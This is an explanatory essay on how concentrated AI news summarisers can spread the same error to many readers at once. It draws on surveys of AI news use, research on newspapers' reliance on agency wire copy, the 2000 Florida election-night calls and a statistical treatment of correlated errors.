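# Correlated errors when one AI model summarises the news for millions

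## News summaries written by AI, and who reads them

AI news summaries are short accounts of current events that a computer program writes from longer reports. They appear in chatbots, at the top of search results, in phone alerts and on newspapers' websites. Like summaries that people write, they are sometimes wrong, but a few companies supply them to very large audiences, so one mistake can reach many readers at once.

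Suppose a town council votes to keep a maternity ward open until March and then review the decision. Twenty newspapers cover the vote, and one wrongly reports that the ward will close in March. The other nineteen carry the correct version, so anyone who reads two papers has a fair chance of noticing the conflict, and the hospital will probably call the editor. If a chatbot instead makes the same error in the summary it gives to everyone who asks about the vote, two neighbours who both asked will confirm each other's mistake. Agreement between accounts is normally a reason for confidence, but here it provides none because both accounts come from the same summary.

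### Language models and summarisers

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to estimate what text is likely to come next. To summarise an article, it writes one word or part of a word at a time, each time computing a probability for every possible continuation and picking one. Companies train their models to stay close to the article, but the basic procedure does not compare the finished sentences with the original.

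A summariser is an AI system that condenses one or more news reports into a shorter text. It consists of a language model and whatever its developer has built around it. This usually includes retrieval, which fetches articles or web pages before the system writes the summary. So a summary can go wrong either because the model garbled a good article or because retrieval fetched a bad one.

People come across AI news summaries in several places. In a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, the reader types a question and gets an answer, often with links. Search engines put a similar answer above the ordinary results. Google calls its version AI Overviews, and its AI Mode turns the search into a conversation. Some browsers have a button that summarises the open page. Some phones combine several news alerts into a single line, and some news sites place AI-written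 bullet points above the article.

These settings differ in how easily readers can check the summary. Bullet points sit directly above the text they condense, so readers can check them by scrolling down. A chatbot answer that combines reports from five outlets at best links to all five, and the reader has to open each one separately.

### Sharing a product, a model or a source

The simplest way for readers to end up with the same mistake is to use the same product. Millions of people use one chatbot, and if it misreports a council vote, it may do so for all of them. People who use a rival chatbot may well avoid the error.

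It is hard to tell from outside whether two products share a model. Companies sell access to their language models, so a browser button, a newspaper's bullet-point tool and a phone assistant can run on the same model under three brand names. Google has integrated Gemini into several of its own products, including Android, Search and the Workspace office software, according to TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* (2026). A reader who checks an answer in Google Search against the Gemini app may have consulted the same family of models twice. Researchers call it a monoculture when many people or organisations depend on the same model, or on models that behave alike.

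Different models can also draw on the same articles. If a news agency's report gives the wrong month for the council vote, chatbots from competing companies can all retrieve that report, summarise it faithfully and repeat the mistake. Newspapers that printed agency copy ran this risk long before AI. Switching to another model doesn't reduce the risk, so the reader needs a second piece of reporting to catch the error.

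Even people who use the same product do not all see the same words. A model usually picks each word at random from the likely candidates, favouring the likelier ones, so two people who send the same question a minute apart get different sentences. The reader's phrasing, language, location and earlier conversation can also shape the answer. Companies replace their models from time to time, and the articles a product retrieves will change as a story develops. An error that depends on the random choice of words will therefore appear in only some answers.

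Still, different wording doesn't reliably mean different substance. If the model tends to read "open until March" as a closing date, a thousand newly generated answers can all contain that mistake, each worded differently.

Stored answers make outputs more alike. Writing an answer takes computing time, so a service can save its answer to a common question and send it to the next person who asks. Bullet points on a news site are the extreme case, since a tool normally writes them once and every visitor sees the same ones. Suppose the model gets the council vote wrong in 30 of every 100 fresh attempts. If each reader gets a new answer, about 30% read the false version, and they live among people who read the true one. If all readers get one stored answer, there is a 30% chance that everyone reads the false version and a 70% chance that no one does.

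### How many people read them

The Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at the University of Oxford, published two large surveys in 2026 that are relevant to how many people read AI news summaries. The Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers nine countries, six of which its researchers have followed since 2024. Simon (2026), one of those researchers, sets out the main results in *AI is becoming an information gateway*. The Institute's annual Digital News Report covers 48 markets. Its AI figures, which count only standalone chatbots, appear in the Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) and, at more length, in its *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026).

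Another source for the United States is an August 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports its results on chatbots, and *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports its results on search.

| What people reported | Share in 2026 | Earlier | Respondents | Source |
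|---|---|---|---|---|
| **News** | | | | |
| Used AI for news in the past week | 9% | 6% (2025), 3% (2024) | Six countries | Simon |
| Used a chatbot for news in the past week | 10% | 7% (2025) | 48 markets | Reuters Institute |
| Saw a bullet-point AI news summary in the past week | 20% | | Nine countries | Simon |
| Get news from chatbots at least sometimes | 15% | 9% (2025) | US adults | Haner |
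| **Information of any kind** | | | | |
| Used AI to get information in the past week | 38% | 24% (2025), 11% (2024) | Surveyed countries | Simon |
| Saw AI answers in search in the past week | 57% | | Surveyed countries | Simon |
| See AI summaries in search often or extremely often | 59% | 45% (2025) | US adults | Eddy |

The search figures in the lower half of the table mostly show how many people now see a machine-written paragraph before any links, rather than how many see AI summaries of news. Many of the 57% who saw an AI answer in search may have been looking for something else, such as a recipe. The Reuters Institute also notes that Google switches off AI Overviews for certain queries, particularly those about breaking or developing stories, though more contextual questions about a story can still bring one up.

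Most people still don't deliberately get news from AI. Only 1% of people in the Digital News Report call AI their main source of news, and 65% of American adults in Pew's survey never get news from chatbots. Weekly use of AI for news varies considerably by age and country. It is 17% in the youngest group and 5% in the oldest, and 14% in South Korea compared with 4% in the United Kingdom.

The Reuters Institute found no growth in the United States over the year, while Haner reports a rise from 9% to 15% in Pew's survey. Both may be right, because the Institute asked in January about the past week, and Pew asked in late August about getting news this way "at least sometimes".

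More than twice as many people came across a bullet-point summary as used AI for news deliberately. The summary figure is probably the least reliable in the table, because it depends on readers noticing the bullet points and realising that a machine wrote them. Still, counting only chatbot users seems to miss much of the audience for AI news summaries.

### Trust, and how often readers check

Across the Digital News Report's markets, only 20% of people trust news from chatbots, compared with 37% who trust most news most of the time. Among people who use chatbots, 44% trust news from them, compared with 17% of non-users. Simon reports a higher figure, 72%, for people in the nine-country survey who used AI for news. The two surveys used different questions and sampled different groups, so the gap between 44% and 72% is not evidence of a trend. The figures also don't show that using chatbots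 makes people trust them, since people who distrust chatbots have a reason to avoid them. The Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025* (2025) found that half of those who had seen AI answers in search, on any subject, trusted them.

In the nine-country survey, 64% of users gave faster and easier answers as a reason for using AI, and 21% said they got more reliable information from it than from other sources. Of the Americans who ever get news from chatbots, 57% told Pew that they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. That figure covers only the errors that readers caught, or believed they had caught, so it would leave out a false sentence that reads smoothly and matches what a colleague read that morning.

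The obvious way to check an AI summary is to open the original article. According to the Reuters Institute, 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the source, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. The figures for search (44%) and social media (36%) are similar, though they describe quite different groups of users.

The Institute also publishes a figure of 4% for the same habit, which is lower because it is a share of all respondents in 27 markets, and only 9% of them use chatbots for news. The 2025 report found less checking of AI answers in search. Of the people who saw these answers, a third consistently clicked through and 28% rarely or never did, though the question covered all kinds of information, not just news.

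These answers are self-reported, and people may well overstate how often they check sources. Even taken at face value, they mean that more than half of chatbot news users do not regularly open the source. Those who do are more likely than search users to say they want to verify the story. This is encouraging, but clicking through exposes only mistakes that the summariser introduced, not those already in the article.

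These readers' news habits are a better safeguard. The Reuters Institute places 38% of them in its "news lover" group, compared with 22% of all respondents, and finds them far more likely than others to visit several outlets. Many of them will come across a second account of the council vote without looking for one.

But that second account will rarely come from another chatbot. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) found that 86% of American users of chatbot apps regularly used only one in the second quarter of 2026, counting regular use as opening the app at least five times in a month. A third of the people who use chatbots for news also ask them to assess how reliable a news source is, so for those readers the chatbot supplies both the summary and the check on it.

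### How few companies supply them

Estimates of concentration depend heavily on what is counted, and the available ones cover all uses of AI, not just news. According to data from the research firm Sensor Tower, reported by TechRadar, ChatGPT had 46.4% of the global market for AI assistants in May 2026, Gemini 27.7%, Claude 10.3% and all others about 16%. ChatGPT's share had fallen below half for the first time, and it had more than 1.1 billion monthly users.

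Counting sessions gives a different result. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate for September 2026 in which ChatGPT had far more visits than the other five chatbots combined.

A rough calculation shows how much it matters whether we count users or sessions. If the Sensor Tower shares describe users, two users picked at random have about a 30% chance of relying on the same assistant. Under the Graphite estimate, two sessions picked at random have about a two-in-three chance of both being on ChatGPT. Sessions seem the better guide to shared errors, because mistakes reach people one answer at a time, but counting only the sessions in which somebody asked about the news would be better still.

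Smaller chatbots add less variety than their number suggests. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an analysis of web traffic from June 2026, treats ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as covering essentially the whole audience, because people who visit other chatbot sites almost always also visit one of those three. It excludes AI that other companies have built into their own products. Chatbots with different brand names can also share underlying models. In the Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026), 44% of US adults say they ever use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 17% Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft originally built Copilot on OpenAI's models.

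Search is even more concentrated, and larger. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* reports Google's own count of over 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews in May 2026 and more than a billion for AI Mode. Google Search is therefore probably the biggest single supplier of AI summaries of any kind, although it is also the one that limits them for breaking news.

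### Errors, and errors in common

An error is a false statement in a summary. The summariser may introduce it, for example by turning "open until March, then a review" into "closing in March", or copy it from the article. An omission leaves out something the reader needed, such as the review. An unsupported claim, which may be true, is one that the source neither makes nor contradicts. For example, a summary may say that a vote followed weeks of protest when the article never mentions protests.

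Framing is the choice of which facts to include and emphasise, which shapes what readers think a story is about. Two summaries of the vote can both be factually correct, yet one can present it as being about the hospital's budget and the other as being about safety in childbirth.

Error correlation is how much more often two sources are wrong about the same stories than would be expected by chance, given their separate error rates. If two summarisers each get 10 stories in 100 wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, they should both be wrong about roughly one story in 100. If they are both wrong about six, their errors are correlated.

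An ordinary accuracy score does not measure this. Suppose the twenty newspapers have equal shares of the town's readers, and each gets one story in twenty wrong, never the same story as another paper. On any given story, 5% of the town is wrong. If a single summariser with the same error rate replaces all twenty papers, the whole town is wrong about one story in twenty. Each reader is mistaken as often as before, but when the summariser makes an error, no neighbour has the correct version.

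## What shared wire copy did to newspapers

A wire service, or news agency, sells the same reports to many newspapers, broadcasters and websites. The oldest agencies date from the first half of the nineteenth century. Researchers have measured how much text the agencies' customers share, and whether they also cover the same topics in the same tone. There is much less research on what happens when the shared report is wrong.

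### How a wire service works

Few newspapers will send anyone to the council meeting about the maternity ward. An agency can send one reporter, whose report goes to an agency editor and then to every subscriber at once. Each subscriber can print it whole, shorten it, add its own reporting or ignore it. The agency usually sends updated versions later. *The Production of Information in an Online World* (Cagé, Hervé and Viaud, 2016) found that Agence France-Presse (AFP) typically sent 12 dispatches about an event it covered, starting with a few lines and adding detail during the day.

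Newspapers use shared wire copy mainly because it saves money. They jointly founded the first news agencies in the 1830s and 1840s to make foreign reporting cheaper and extend its reach, according to *The Agency Makes the (Online) News World Go Round* (Boumans, Trilling and colleagues, 2018). Dutch newspapers did the same in 1934, when they set up the Algemeen Nederlands Persbureau (ANP). The need for wire copy has grown as newsrooms have had more space to fill. British national newspapers averaged 14.6 editorial pages in 1985 and 41 in 2006, while the number of journalists stayed fairly steady, according to *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, a Cardiff University report by Lewis, Williams and colleagues.

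News organisations also generally don't question the accuracy of agency copy, as Boumans and colleagues note. That trust is part of what makes the copy useful, because an editor who rechecked every report would save little time by subscribing. But it also means that an agency's mistake has a good chance of reaching print.

Few countries can support several news agencies. The Netherlands had three national ones for about a decade. One closed in 2013 after losing an important client, and ANP took over another the following year, which left ANP as the only one.

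### How much of the news is copied

Boumans and colleagues compared all 119,452 items that ANP issued in 2014 with 247,161 articles from the print and online editions of three Dutch newspapers and from Nu.nl, the country's largest online-only news site. They used a computer program to find articles whose vocabulary closely matched that of an ANP item from the same day or the two days before. They set the similarity threshold high enough that, in the matches they checked by hand, most of the content was identical.

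By this measure, 75% of Nu.nl's articles came from ANP. The average was 68% for online news and 23% for print. The free newspaper Metro raised the print average with 48%, compared with 16% for the quality paper de Volkskrant and 12% for the popular paper De Telegraaf. The online figures for those two paid papers cover only articles outside the paywall, so they probably overstate how much the full websites depended on ANP.

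Online editors typically shortened ANP reports and changed only one or two words. Nu.nl used ANP copy more often than the other sites but rewrote it more heavily. Rewriting may make an article read better, but it doesn't protect against errors in the original. A journalist who works only from an agency report that gives the wrong month will repeat the mistake in the rewritten article.

Newspapers that use a lot of agency copy can still differ, because each can choose different items from the same supply. Welbers, van Atteveldt and colleagues (2016), in *A Gatekeeper among Gatekeepers*, tested this with political news in five Dutch national newspapers. Four of the papers subscribed to the news agency ANP. On their websites, 50% to 75% of political articles in the first half of 2013 were full or partial copies of ANP reports, and half of the copies appeared within 12 minutes of the ANP report.

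The researchers then counted how often two papers had drawn on the same ANP items. For three of the websites the overlap was above 90%. For most pairs of print editions it was below 30%, and the highest was 42%. Print editors chose differently even though they had the same agency and the same day's events to choose from. But the three websites belonged to one company, which had put a central editorial board in charge of their general news in 2011, so some of their similarity comes from shared editors rather than a shared agency.

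Copying in France was just as quick. Cagé and colleagues collected what 86 news outlets, including AFP, published online in 2013 and grouped the articles into about 25,000 events. They then checked each article for passages identical to earlier coverage of the same event. On average, 36% of an article's text was new, and in half of the articles 14% or less was new. A second outlet had the story within 230 seconds in a quarter of cases and within 25 minutes in half. Some websites publish AFP copy automatically, so when AFP broke a story, a second outlet sometimes had it within one second.

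In one of their examples, a story passed through several news outlets in 40 minutes. At 6:01 on the morning of 21 October 2013, Le Monde reported that the US National Security Agency had accessed more than 70 million French phone records in a month. AFP had received the story from Le Monde in advance and sent out two dispatches within the minute; three-quarters of the longer one was Le Monde's text. At 6:29 the radio station RTL published an article that was 81% AFP copy, and at 6:40 the magazine Le Nouvel Observateur published one that was 89% AFP copy. A reader who checked one against the other would have found that they agreed, but both relied on Le Monde's reporting. In this case the copying was at least open, since 100 of the 115 articles from other outlets named Le Monde as the source.

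British newspapers were less open about using wire copy. Lewis and colleagues traced the origins of 2,207 domestic news stories from two weeks of 2006 in four quality dailies and the Daily Mail. They judged 30% to be near-copies of material from agencies or other media, and a further 19% to depend largely on it. When they added public relations material such as press releases, 60% of the stories came wholly or mainly from ready-made text. Only 1% carried an agency credit. The Daily Telegraph, for example, ran a front-page story about broken sewer pipes at Wembley stadium under its own reporter's name. Most of the facts and quotations were in the previous day's copy from the Press Association, the main British agency, and the rest had appeared in two other newspapers.

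### Why the counts differ

Nicholls (2019) found a much lower figure in *Detecting Textual Reuse in News Stories, At Scale*. He collected about 162,000 articles that leading British and American news outlets published online in one month of 2017. He then searched them for seven-word sequences that had appeared earlier in other outlets, in 125,508 agency reports or in press releases. He classed 70.1% of the text as original and 27.3% as agency copy. Press releases accounted for only 0.05%, though he had releases from just one distributor and warns that journalists now receive much of this material by email.

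Nicholls found that 70% of text was original and Cagé and colleagues found 36%, but most of the gap may come from the choice of articles. Cagé and colleagues measured originality only for events covered by at least two outlets and more than ten articles in total. That excluded two-thirds of the articles they had collected, including much local news. The articles they kept made up 40.4% of all the text, and 32% of that text was original. If everything they excluded was original, the share for French online news as a whole would be about 73%, close to Nicholls's result. This is an upper limit, because some of the excluded articles must have contained copied text too.

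When a website updates its own story and keeps most of the wording, Cagé and colleagues count the repeated text as unoriginal, but Nicholls leaves it out of the calculation.

Comparing either study with the Cardiff figures is harder, because Lewis and colleagues counted stories rather than words and relied on human judgement. Suppose a 400-word article on the council vote takes 240 words from an agency. The Cardiff researchers would record one story that came mainly from the wire, while Nicholls would record 60% agency text. If the journalist rewrote the agency's report completely, the Cardiff researchers could still recognise the source from its facts and quotations, but Nicholls's program would find almost no matching text. Nicholls says that in the stories he read that clearly derived from a rival, the rewriting was so thorough that it was hard to distinguish from coincidence.

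All these figures give an article with ten readers the same weight as one with a million. In France, this overstates how much copied text people read. The 2017 version of *The Production of Information in an Online World* reports that original text made up 32.6% of online content but 57.8% of what people consumed. The version published in 2019 concludes that outlets producing original content tend to attract more viewers.

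The Cardiff approach seems more relevant to shared errors, because paraphrasing a false claim doesn't correct it. But none of these figures is an error rate. Boumans and colleagues regard agencies as high-quality sources, and an agency reporter who attended a meeting may well report it more accurately than an overworked journalist who did not. Newspapers that switch to agency copy could therefore make fewer mistakes in total while sharing more of them.

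### Topics and tone

An agency also decides how many stories to send about each subject. Whitney and Becker (1982), in *'Keeping the Gates' for Gatekeepers*, tested whether editors reproduce that mix. They gave 46 editors at newspapers and television stations in Columbus and Dayton, Ohio, two sets of 98 opening paragraphs from news stories, and each editor picked 21 from each set. One set had roughly the usual agency mix, with many international and political stories and few about labour. The other had 14 stories on each of seven topics. A panel had rated the stories beforehand so that, within each topic, the two sets were about equally newsworthy.

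| Topic | Usual mix: supplied | Usual mix: chosen | Equal mix: supplied | Equal mix: chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 5.1% | 5.3% | 14.3% | 11.0% |
| Accidents and disasters | 7.1% | 7.3% | 14.3% | 20.7% |
| Crime and vice | 11.2% | 14.5% | 14.3% | 16.0% |
| Human interest | 14.3% | 17.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| National | 16.3% | 19.8% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| Political | 21.4% | 21.7% | 14.3% | 9.7% |
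| International | 24.5% | 13.4% | 14.3% | 8.7% |

With the usual mix, the editors' choices followed the supply closely except for international news (the correlation across the seven topics was 0.71). When they chose from the equal set, they did not rebuild the usual mix. Political stories, for example, fell from 21.7% of their choices to 9.7%. If the pattern arose simply because editors and agencies agree about what counts as news, the editors should have rebuilt it.

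Whitney and Becker conclude that editors adopt the agency's proportions more or less uncritically. That may slightly overstate the finding, because an editor who picked stories at random would also end up with roughly the proportions supplied. The experiment is better evidence that editors don't correct the agency's mix than that they use it as a guide. The distinction makes little difference to readers, because either way, if the agency sends twice as many political stories, more of them will probably get into the paper.

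However, the editors did not pick the same stories. Even in the set with the usual mix, only about a quarter of the items appealed to at least half of the editors. Whitney and Becker also cite an older study of six small Michigan dailies, in which only eight of 764 wire stories ran in all six. Newspapers can therefore grow more alike in the subjects they cover while only some of them print a given false report.

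Shared wire copy may have made campaign coverage less biased. *News Bias and the Telegraph* (Shaw, 1967) examined how Wisconsin's English-language dailies covered presidential campaigns from 1852 to 1916, using 1,097 campaign stories from a sample of 441 issues. Shaw coded a story as biased if its value judgements would leave a present-day reader with a good or bad feeling about a candidate. Between the elections of 1880 and 1884, the share of stories that arrived by telegraph rose from 47.4% to 88.5%, and the share of biased stories fell from 42.1% to 3.3%.

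The timing has a plausible explanation. Agencies sold the same copy to newspapers that supported different parties, so partisan reports would have driven away customers. Meanwhile, wire copy was becoming easier to get. Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, nearly doubled its miles of wire between 1880 and 1884, and the prices of telegrams and newsprint were falling.

But replacing local stories with wire stories can't account for the whole change. In the elections up to 1880, Shaw judged 53% of non-wire stories biased. He also judged 23.2% of wire stories biased, mainly because newspapers had inserted their own comments into them. At those rates, the switch to wire copy would have lowered the overall share of biased stories only to about 27%. Editors must also have stopped adding comments to wire stories, and non-wire stories became less partisan too. Shaw suggests that local reporters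 may have learned to imitate the wire style, though he says this would need a separate study. American newspapers were also becoming more independent of political parties in this period, which could have caused some of the decline even without the telegraph.

A more neutral press also gives readers less to compare. In 1880 someone who read both a Republican and a Democratic paper could compare them to see where each was slanting the news. By 1884 both papers might well have carried the same dispatch. AI summaries may soften partisan language in a similar way, as a later section discusses.

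### Rivals and sister stations

Newspapers can become alike without sharing a news agency, because journalists read each other's work. Pablo Boczkowski, a communication researcher, observed editorial work at two Argentine newspapers. According to Nicholls's summary of this research, journalists routinely scan competitors' output for stories and often rewrite what they find. Cagé and colleagues cite Boczkowski as showing that what the two papers published online grew more similar.

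Editors have sensible reasons to watch rival newspapers, whose stories give them tips and help them confirm their own sense of what is news. But as a result, several newspapers can appear to have independently judged a story important when all but one were following the first.

The Dutch newspaper NRC Handelsblad shows how hard it is to stop relying on a news agency. It cancelled its subscription to the agency ANP in 2010, and Welbers and colleagues found that by 2013 its print edition contained far fewer near-copies of ANP reports. But ANP had still been first to report many of the events NRC covered. Some of this is bound to be coincidence, since agencies publish faster than an afternoon newspaper. NRC may also have picked up ANP's news from newspapers that still subscribed, as Dutch copyright law allows news organisations to take bare facts from each other.

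Some local television stations share news under contract. Yanich and Bagozzi (2025) analysed transcripts of newscasts from 861 American stations in the autumn of 2019 for *Reusing the News*, a University of Delaware report. They looked for pairs of stations, linked by a common owner or a service agreement, in which one produced news and the other only presented it. A service agreement can let one station control another's news without owning its licence. They counted a pair as duplicating only if at least half of the five-word sequences in the two stations' newscasts matched exactly.

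Even with that strict test, they found 96 duplicating pairs in 84 of the country's 210 television markets. Duplication was about twice as common among pairs with a service agreement (51%) as among pairs with the same owner (25%), and it was most common in small markets, where viewers have fewer other stations. A viewer there could switch channels to check a report and hear a different presenter read the same script.

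That viewer could not have learned this from ownership records. Stations report their service agreements to the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, but the Commission has no complete list of them, so the researchers had to compile one from station filings, websites and press reports. People who use AI products face a similar difficulty when two brands run on one model. Yanich and Bagozzi counted only pairs of stations with a formal link, so their study doesn't show how alike unconnected stations are.

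### Election night 2000

On election night in November 2000, the American television networks made two wrong calls about Florida, in large part because they relied on shared data. They used a consortium called Voter News Service to predict results. Its members were NBC, ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox and the Associated Press (AP), according to Next TV's *Coulda, shoulda*. FAIR, a media watchdog group, reports that the service interviewed voters as they left 1,400 polling places nationwide and collected returns from 3,500 sample precincts. In Florida it had 45 interview locations and 110 sample precincts. It sent this information and its projections to all its members, and each network decided for itself when to declare a winner.

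Florida's polls closed at 7 p.m. Eastern, except in the western end of the state, which is an hour behind. The early data pointed to a clear win for the Democrat, Al Gore. *How They Blew It* (Shepard, 2001) describes how some of the networks' hired experts distrusted the consortium's projection models, but the networks made their calls anyway. NBC gave Florida to Gore at 7:49, CNN, Fox and CBS followed, and ABC joined them at 8:02. A viewer who then changed channels to check the call would have found all five networks in agreement.

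About two hours later the networks began to take it back. Kathy Frankovic, who directed surveys at CBS News, explained the next day that some exit-poll data and perhaps some precinct data had been poor. Someone had then made a data-entry error in the vote count.

The second mistake came at 2:16 a.m., when Fox declared George W. Bush the winner of Florida, and so of the presidency, according to Democracy Now!'s *Networks Initiate Mass Probe of Election* (2000). CBS followed about four minutes later, and the other networks joined in. By then they were relying mainly on counted votes, but the count included a faulty tally from Volusia County that lowered Gore's total. Gore conceded to Bush, then took the concession back as Bush's lead shrank. The networks withdrew this call too. Bush won Florida after weeks of legal dispute, but the figures available that night did not justify the call.

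Shared data exposed all the networks to the same errors, but only partly explain why the networks acted within minutes of each other. Competition seems to explain the rest. Next TV describes alarm in the CBS newsroom that night when a rival called a state for Gore before CBS had, shortly after the president of CBS News had said that the priority was to get it right. Next TV's *CNN fesses up on election "debacle"* reports that three outside reviewers commissioned by CNN wrote that the networks had "staged a collective drag race".

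The AP belonged to the same consortium but did not call Florida for Bush that night, so an organisation that judged the shared figures more cautiously could avoid the second call. CBS News accepted this in its 87-page review, which found that the whole system was prone to error but that CBS was ultimately responsible for its own calls.

Konner (2003), one of CNN's reviewers, notes that there were mistaken calls in New Mexico and Washington State as well as in Florida.

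The networks proposed two kinds of remedy. Next TV mentions a plan to isolate the people who make the calls so that competition could not sway them. This would reduce imitation but leave everyone with the same bad numbers. CNN planned to sample key precincts in close states itself, which one executive said would cost millions of dollars, according to an AP report by Bauder. This would supply a second set of numbers. The cost helps explain why the networks had pooled their data.

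### Corrections and withdrawals

The networks could retract a call on air to much the same audience that had heard it, but an agency has to correct its reports through its subscribers. For a small mistake, it sends a new version marked as corrected, with a note on what has changed. If newspapers have probably printed the first version, the agency can also send a short correction for them to publish. When a report is wrong in its main point or could be libellous, the agency withdraws it and sends subscribers a notice to remove it, which American agencies call a kill.

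The notice reaches every subscriber through the same channel as the original report, usually within seconds. Each newsroom then decides whether to act on it, and good figures on how many do are scarce. The copying studies don't show this because they were designed to measure how reports spread. Welbers and colleagues, for instance, filtered agency updates out of their data.

Their findings do suggest where corrections are likely to get lost. A website that publishes agency copy automatically may be able to replace it automatically too. Once a journalist has pasted the text into their own article, somebody has to see the agency's correction and remember which article it affects. That is harder when the article doesn't credit the agency, as was nearly always the case in the British papers the Cardiff researchers studied. A newspaper can't recall printed copies, so it can only run a correction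 the next day.

Outlets that copied the report from a subscriber never receive the notice. In France, only 8% of articles with text copied from another outlet named the main outlet they had copied from, so an editor who wanted to warn newsrooms that had copied a report would often not know which ones to call.

Cagé and colleagues describe a disputed story that started with a newspaper rather than an agency. On 30 January 2013, Le Monde reported that Coca-Cola had pulled its advertising from France Télévision, the public broadcaster, after a critical documentary. Eleven outlets covered the story over two days. France Télévision then denied it, and the free newspaper 20 Minutes reported the denial on 1 February. Readers who had seen the story on 30 January and stopped following it would have had no particular reason to look at 20 Minutes two days later.

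### How an AI summariser differs from an agency

The clearest difference between a news agency and an AI summariser is that the agency employs reporters. Boumans and colleagues warn that Dutch online news would lose much of its content if the news agency ANP closed. Closing a summariser would take away a convenient way of getting the news, but the reporting would still exist. A summariser has no one to attend a council meeting or ring the hospital when two accounts disagree. When a chatbot finds that five Dutch news sites agree, all five may be repeating the same ANP report.

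Agencies also put their names on their reports. Subscribers often drop the credit, but some keep it. Nu.nl, for example, credited ANP in 96% of its agency-based articles. A reader who sees the same credit on two websites knows that the second doesn't independently confirm the first. An AI summary usually shows the product's name and perhaps links to several outlets, but it may not show which model wrote it or that the linked articles all came from the same agency report.

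A news agency sends every subscriber the same words. This makes mistakes easy to trace, and most research on copying depends on the wording being identical. Because chatbots vary their wording, a program that searches for seven identical words in a row could miss a false claim that thousands of people have received. The variation also means that some readers may not receive a chatbot's mistake, whereas an error in agency copy goes to every subscriber.

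A news agency knows who its subscribers are and can reach all of them with one message, such as a kill notice telling them not to use a story. A chatbot company may have a record of who asked about a story, but it has no established equivalent of the kill notice. Its readers may have closed the conversation long ago, and many will have repeated the answer to someone else.

An editor usually stands between a news agency and the public, and can hold a report back, shorten it or call someone to check it. The Dutch print editions show that editors can preserve considerable variety even when they all use the same agency, though much of it can disappear when speed matters more, as on the Dutch websites. An editor can still review the output of an AI tool used inside a newsroom, whereas a chatbot's answer goes straight to the reader.

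## The arithmetic of shared errors

In the earlier example of a town with twenty newspapers, either no two papers were ever wrong about the same story or everybody was wrong at once. Most real cases lie between these extremes, and how often large failures happen depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. Suppose again that each paper gets one story in twenty wrong and has 5,000 of the town's 100,000 readers.

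### The average and the spread

Let p be the probability that a paper gets a story wrong (here 5%) and w its share of the readers. The misled share of the town is the sum of w over the papers that got the story wrong. On average each paper contributes w × p, and the shares add up to one, so the average misled share is p, whether or not the papers tend to get the same stories wrong. Over many stories, an average of 5,000 people per story read a false version.

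The correlation r affects only the spread around that average. It is 0 when the papers' mistakes are unrelated and 1 when all the papers are right or wrong together. For a single paper, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is p(1 − p). For the whole town, each paper adds w²p(1 − p), and each pair of papers adds twice the product of their shares times r p(1 − p). Let H be the sum of the squared shares. Because the shares add up to one, the pairs' share products, each counted twice, add up to 1 − H. So:

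Variance of the misled share = p(1 − p)[H + r(1 − H)] = p(1 − p)[r + (1 − r)H]

With twenty equal papers, H is 20 × (1/20)², or 0.05. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is then 4.9 percentage points when r is 0, 17.2 when r is 0.6 and 21.8 when r is 1.

The standard deviation alone doesn't give the odds of a disaster. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, a study of three language models that recommend stocks, points out that correlations between pairs of sources do not settle how often all of them are right or wrong together. Two versions of the town with r = 0.6 illustrate this. In the first, all the papers print one shared report for 60% of stories, and each does its own reporting for the rest. In the second, the papers always work separately, but a few stories are so misleading that most papers get them wrong. (The calculation draws each story's difficulty from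 a beta distribution, as Zhang's model does.)

| Correlation | Average misled | Standard deviation | No paper wrong | Half or more wrong | All twenty wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 4.9 points | 36% | About 1 in 90 million | Practically never |
| 0.6, shared reports | 5% | 17.2 points | 71% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.6, misleading stories | 5% | 17.2 points | 86% | 4.5% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 5% | 21.8 points | 95% | 5% | 5% |

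Shared reports and misleading stories both make it far more likely that half the papers fail at once. But all the papers are about four times as likely to fail together with shared reports as with misleading stories, even though the correlation between any two papers is the same in both cases.

H is also the chance that two readers picked at random use the same source. For AI assistants, this is about 30% by users and about two-thirds by sessions, based on the market figures given earlier. Suppose each assistant is wrong 5% of the time, gives all its users the same answer, and makes mistakes unrelated to its rivals'. The standard deviation is then 11.9 points using the user estimate and 17.8 using the session estimate. So a very concentrated market can produce as much spread as twenty equal sources whose errors have a correlation of 0.6.

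Real chatbots don't give everyone the same answer, which reduces the spread. According to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025), X's chatbot Grok told one user in July 2025 that the authorities had cancelled Hawaii's tsunami warning, then four minutes later correctly told another that evacuations were under way. If c is the error correlation between two users of the same product, the variance for a large audience becomes p(1 − p)[cH + r(1 − H)]. With c at 0.5 instead of 1, the spread falls from 17.8 points to 12.6.

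### The effective number of sources

Another way to express the correlation is to ask how many unrelated sources would produce the same spread. For n equal sources the answer is:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Twenty papers whose errors have a pairwise correlation of r = 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.6 papers with unrelated errors. Adding papers barely helps, because this effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 1.67 here. Going from twenty papers to a hundred raises it by about 0.04. When audiences are unequal, the effective number is 1/[r + (1 − r)H], where H is the sum of the squared audience shares.

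Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula above to nine language models that answered the same test questions and found that they were worth about 2.2 independent models.

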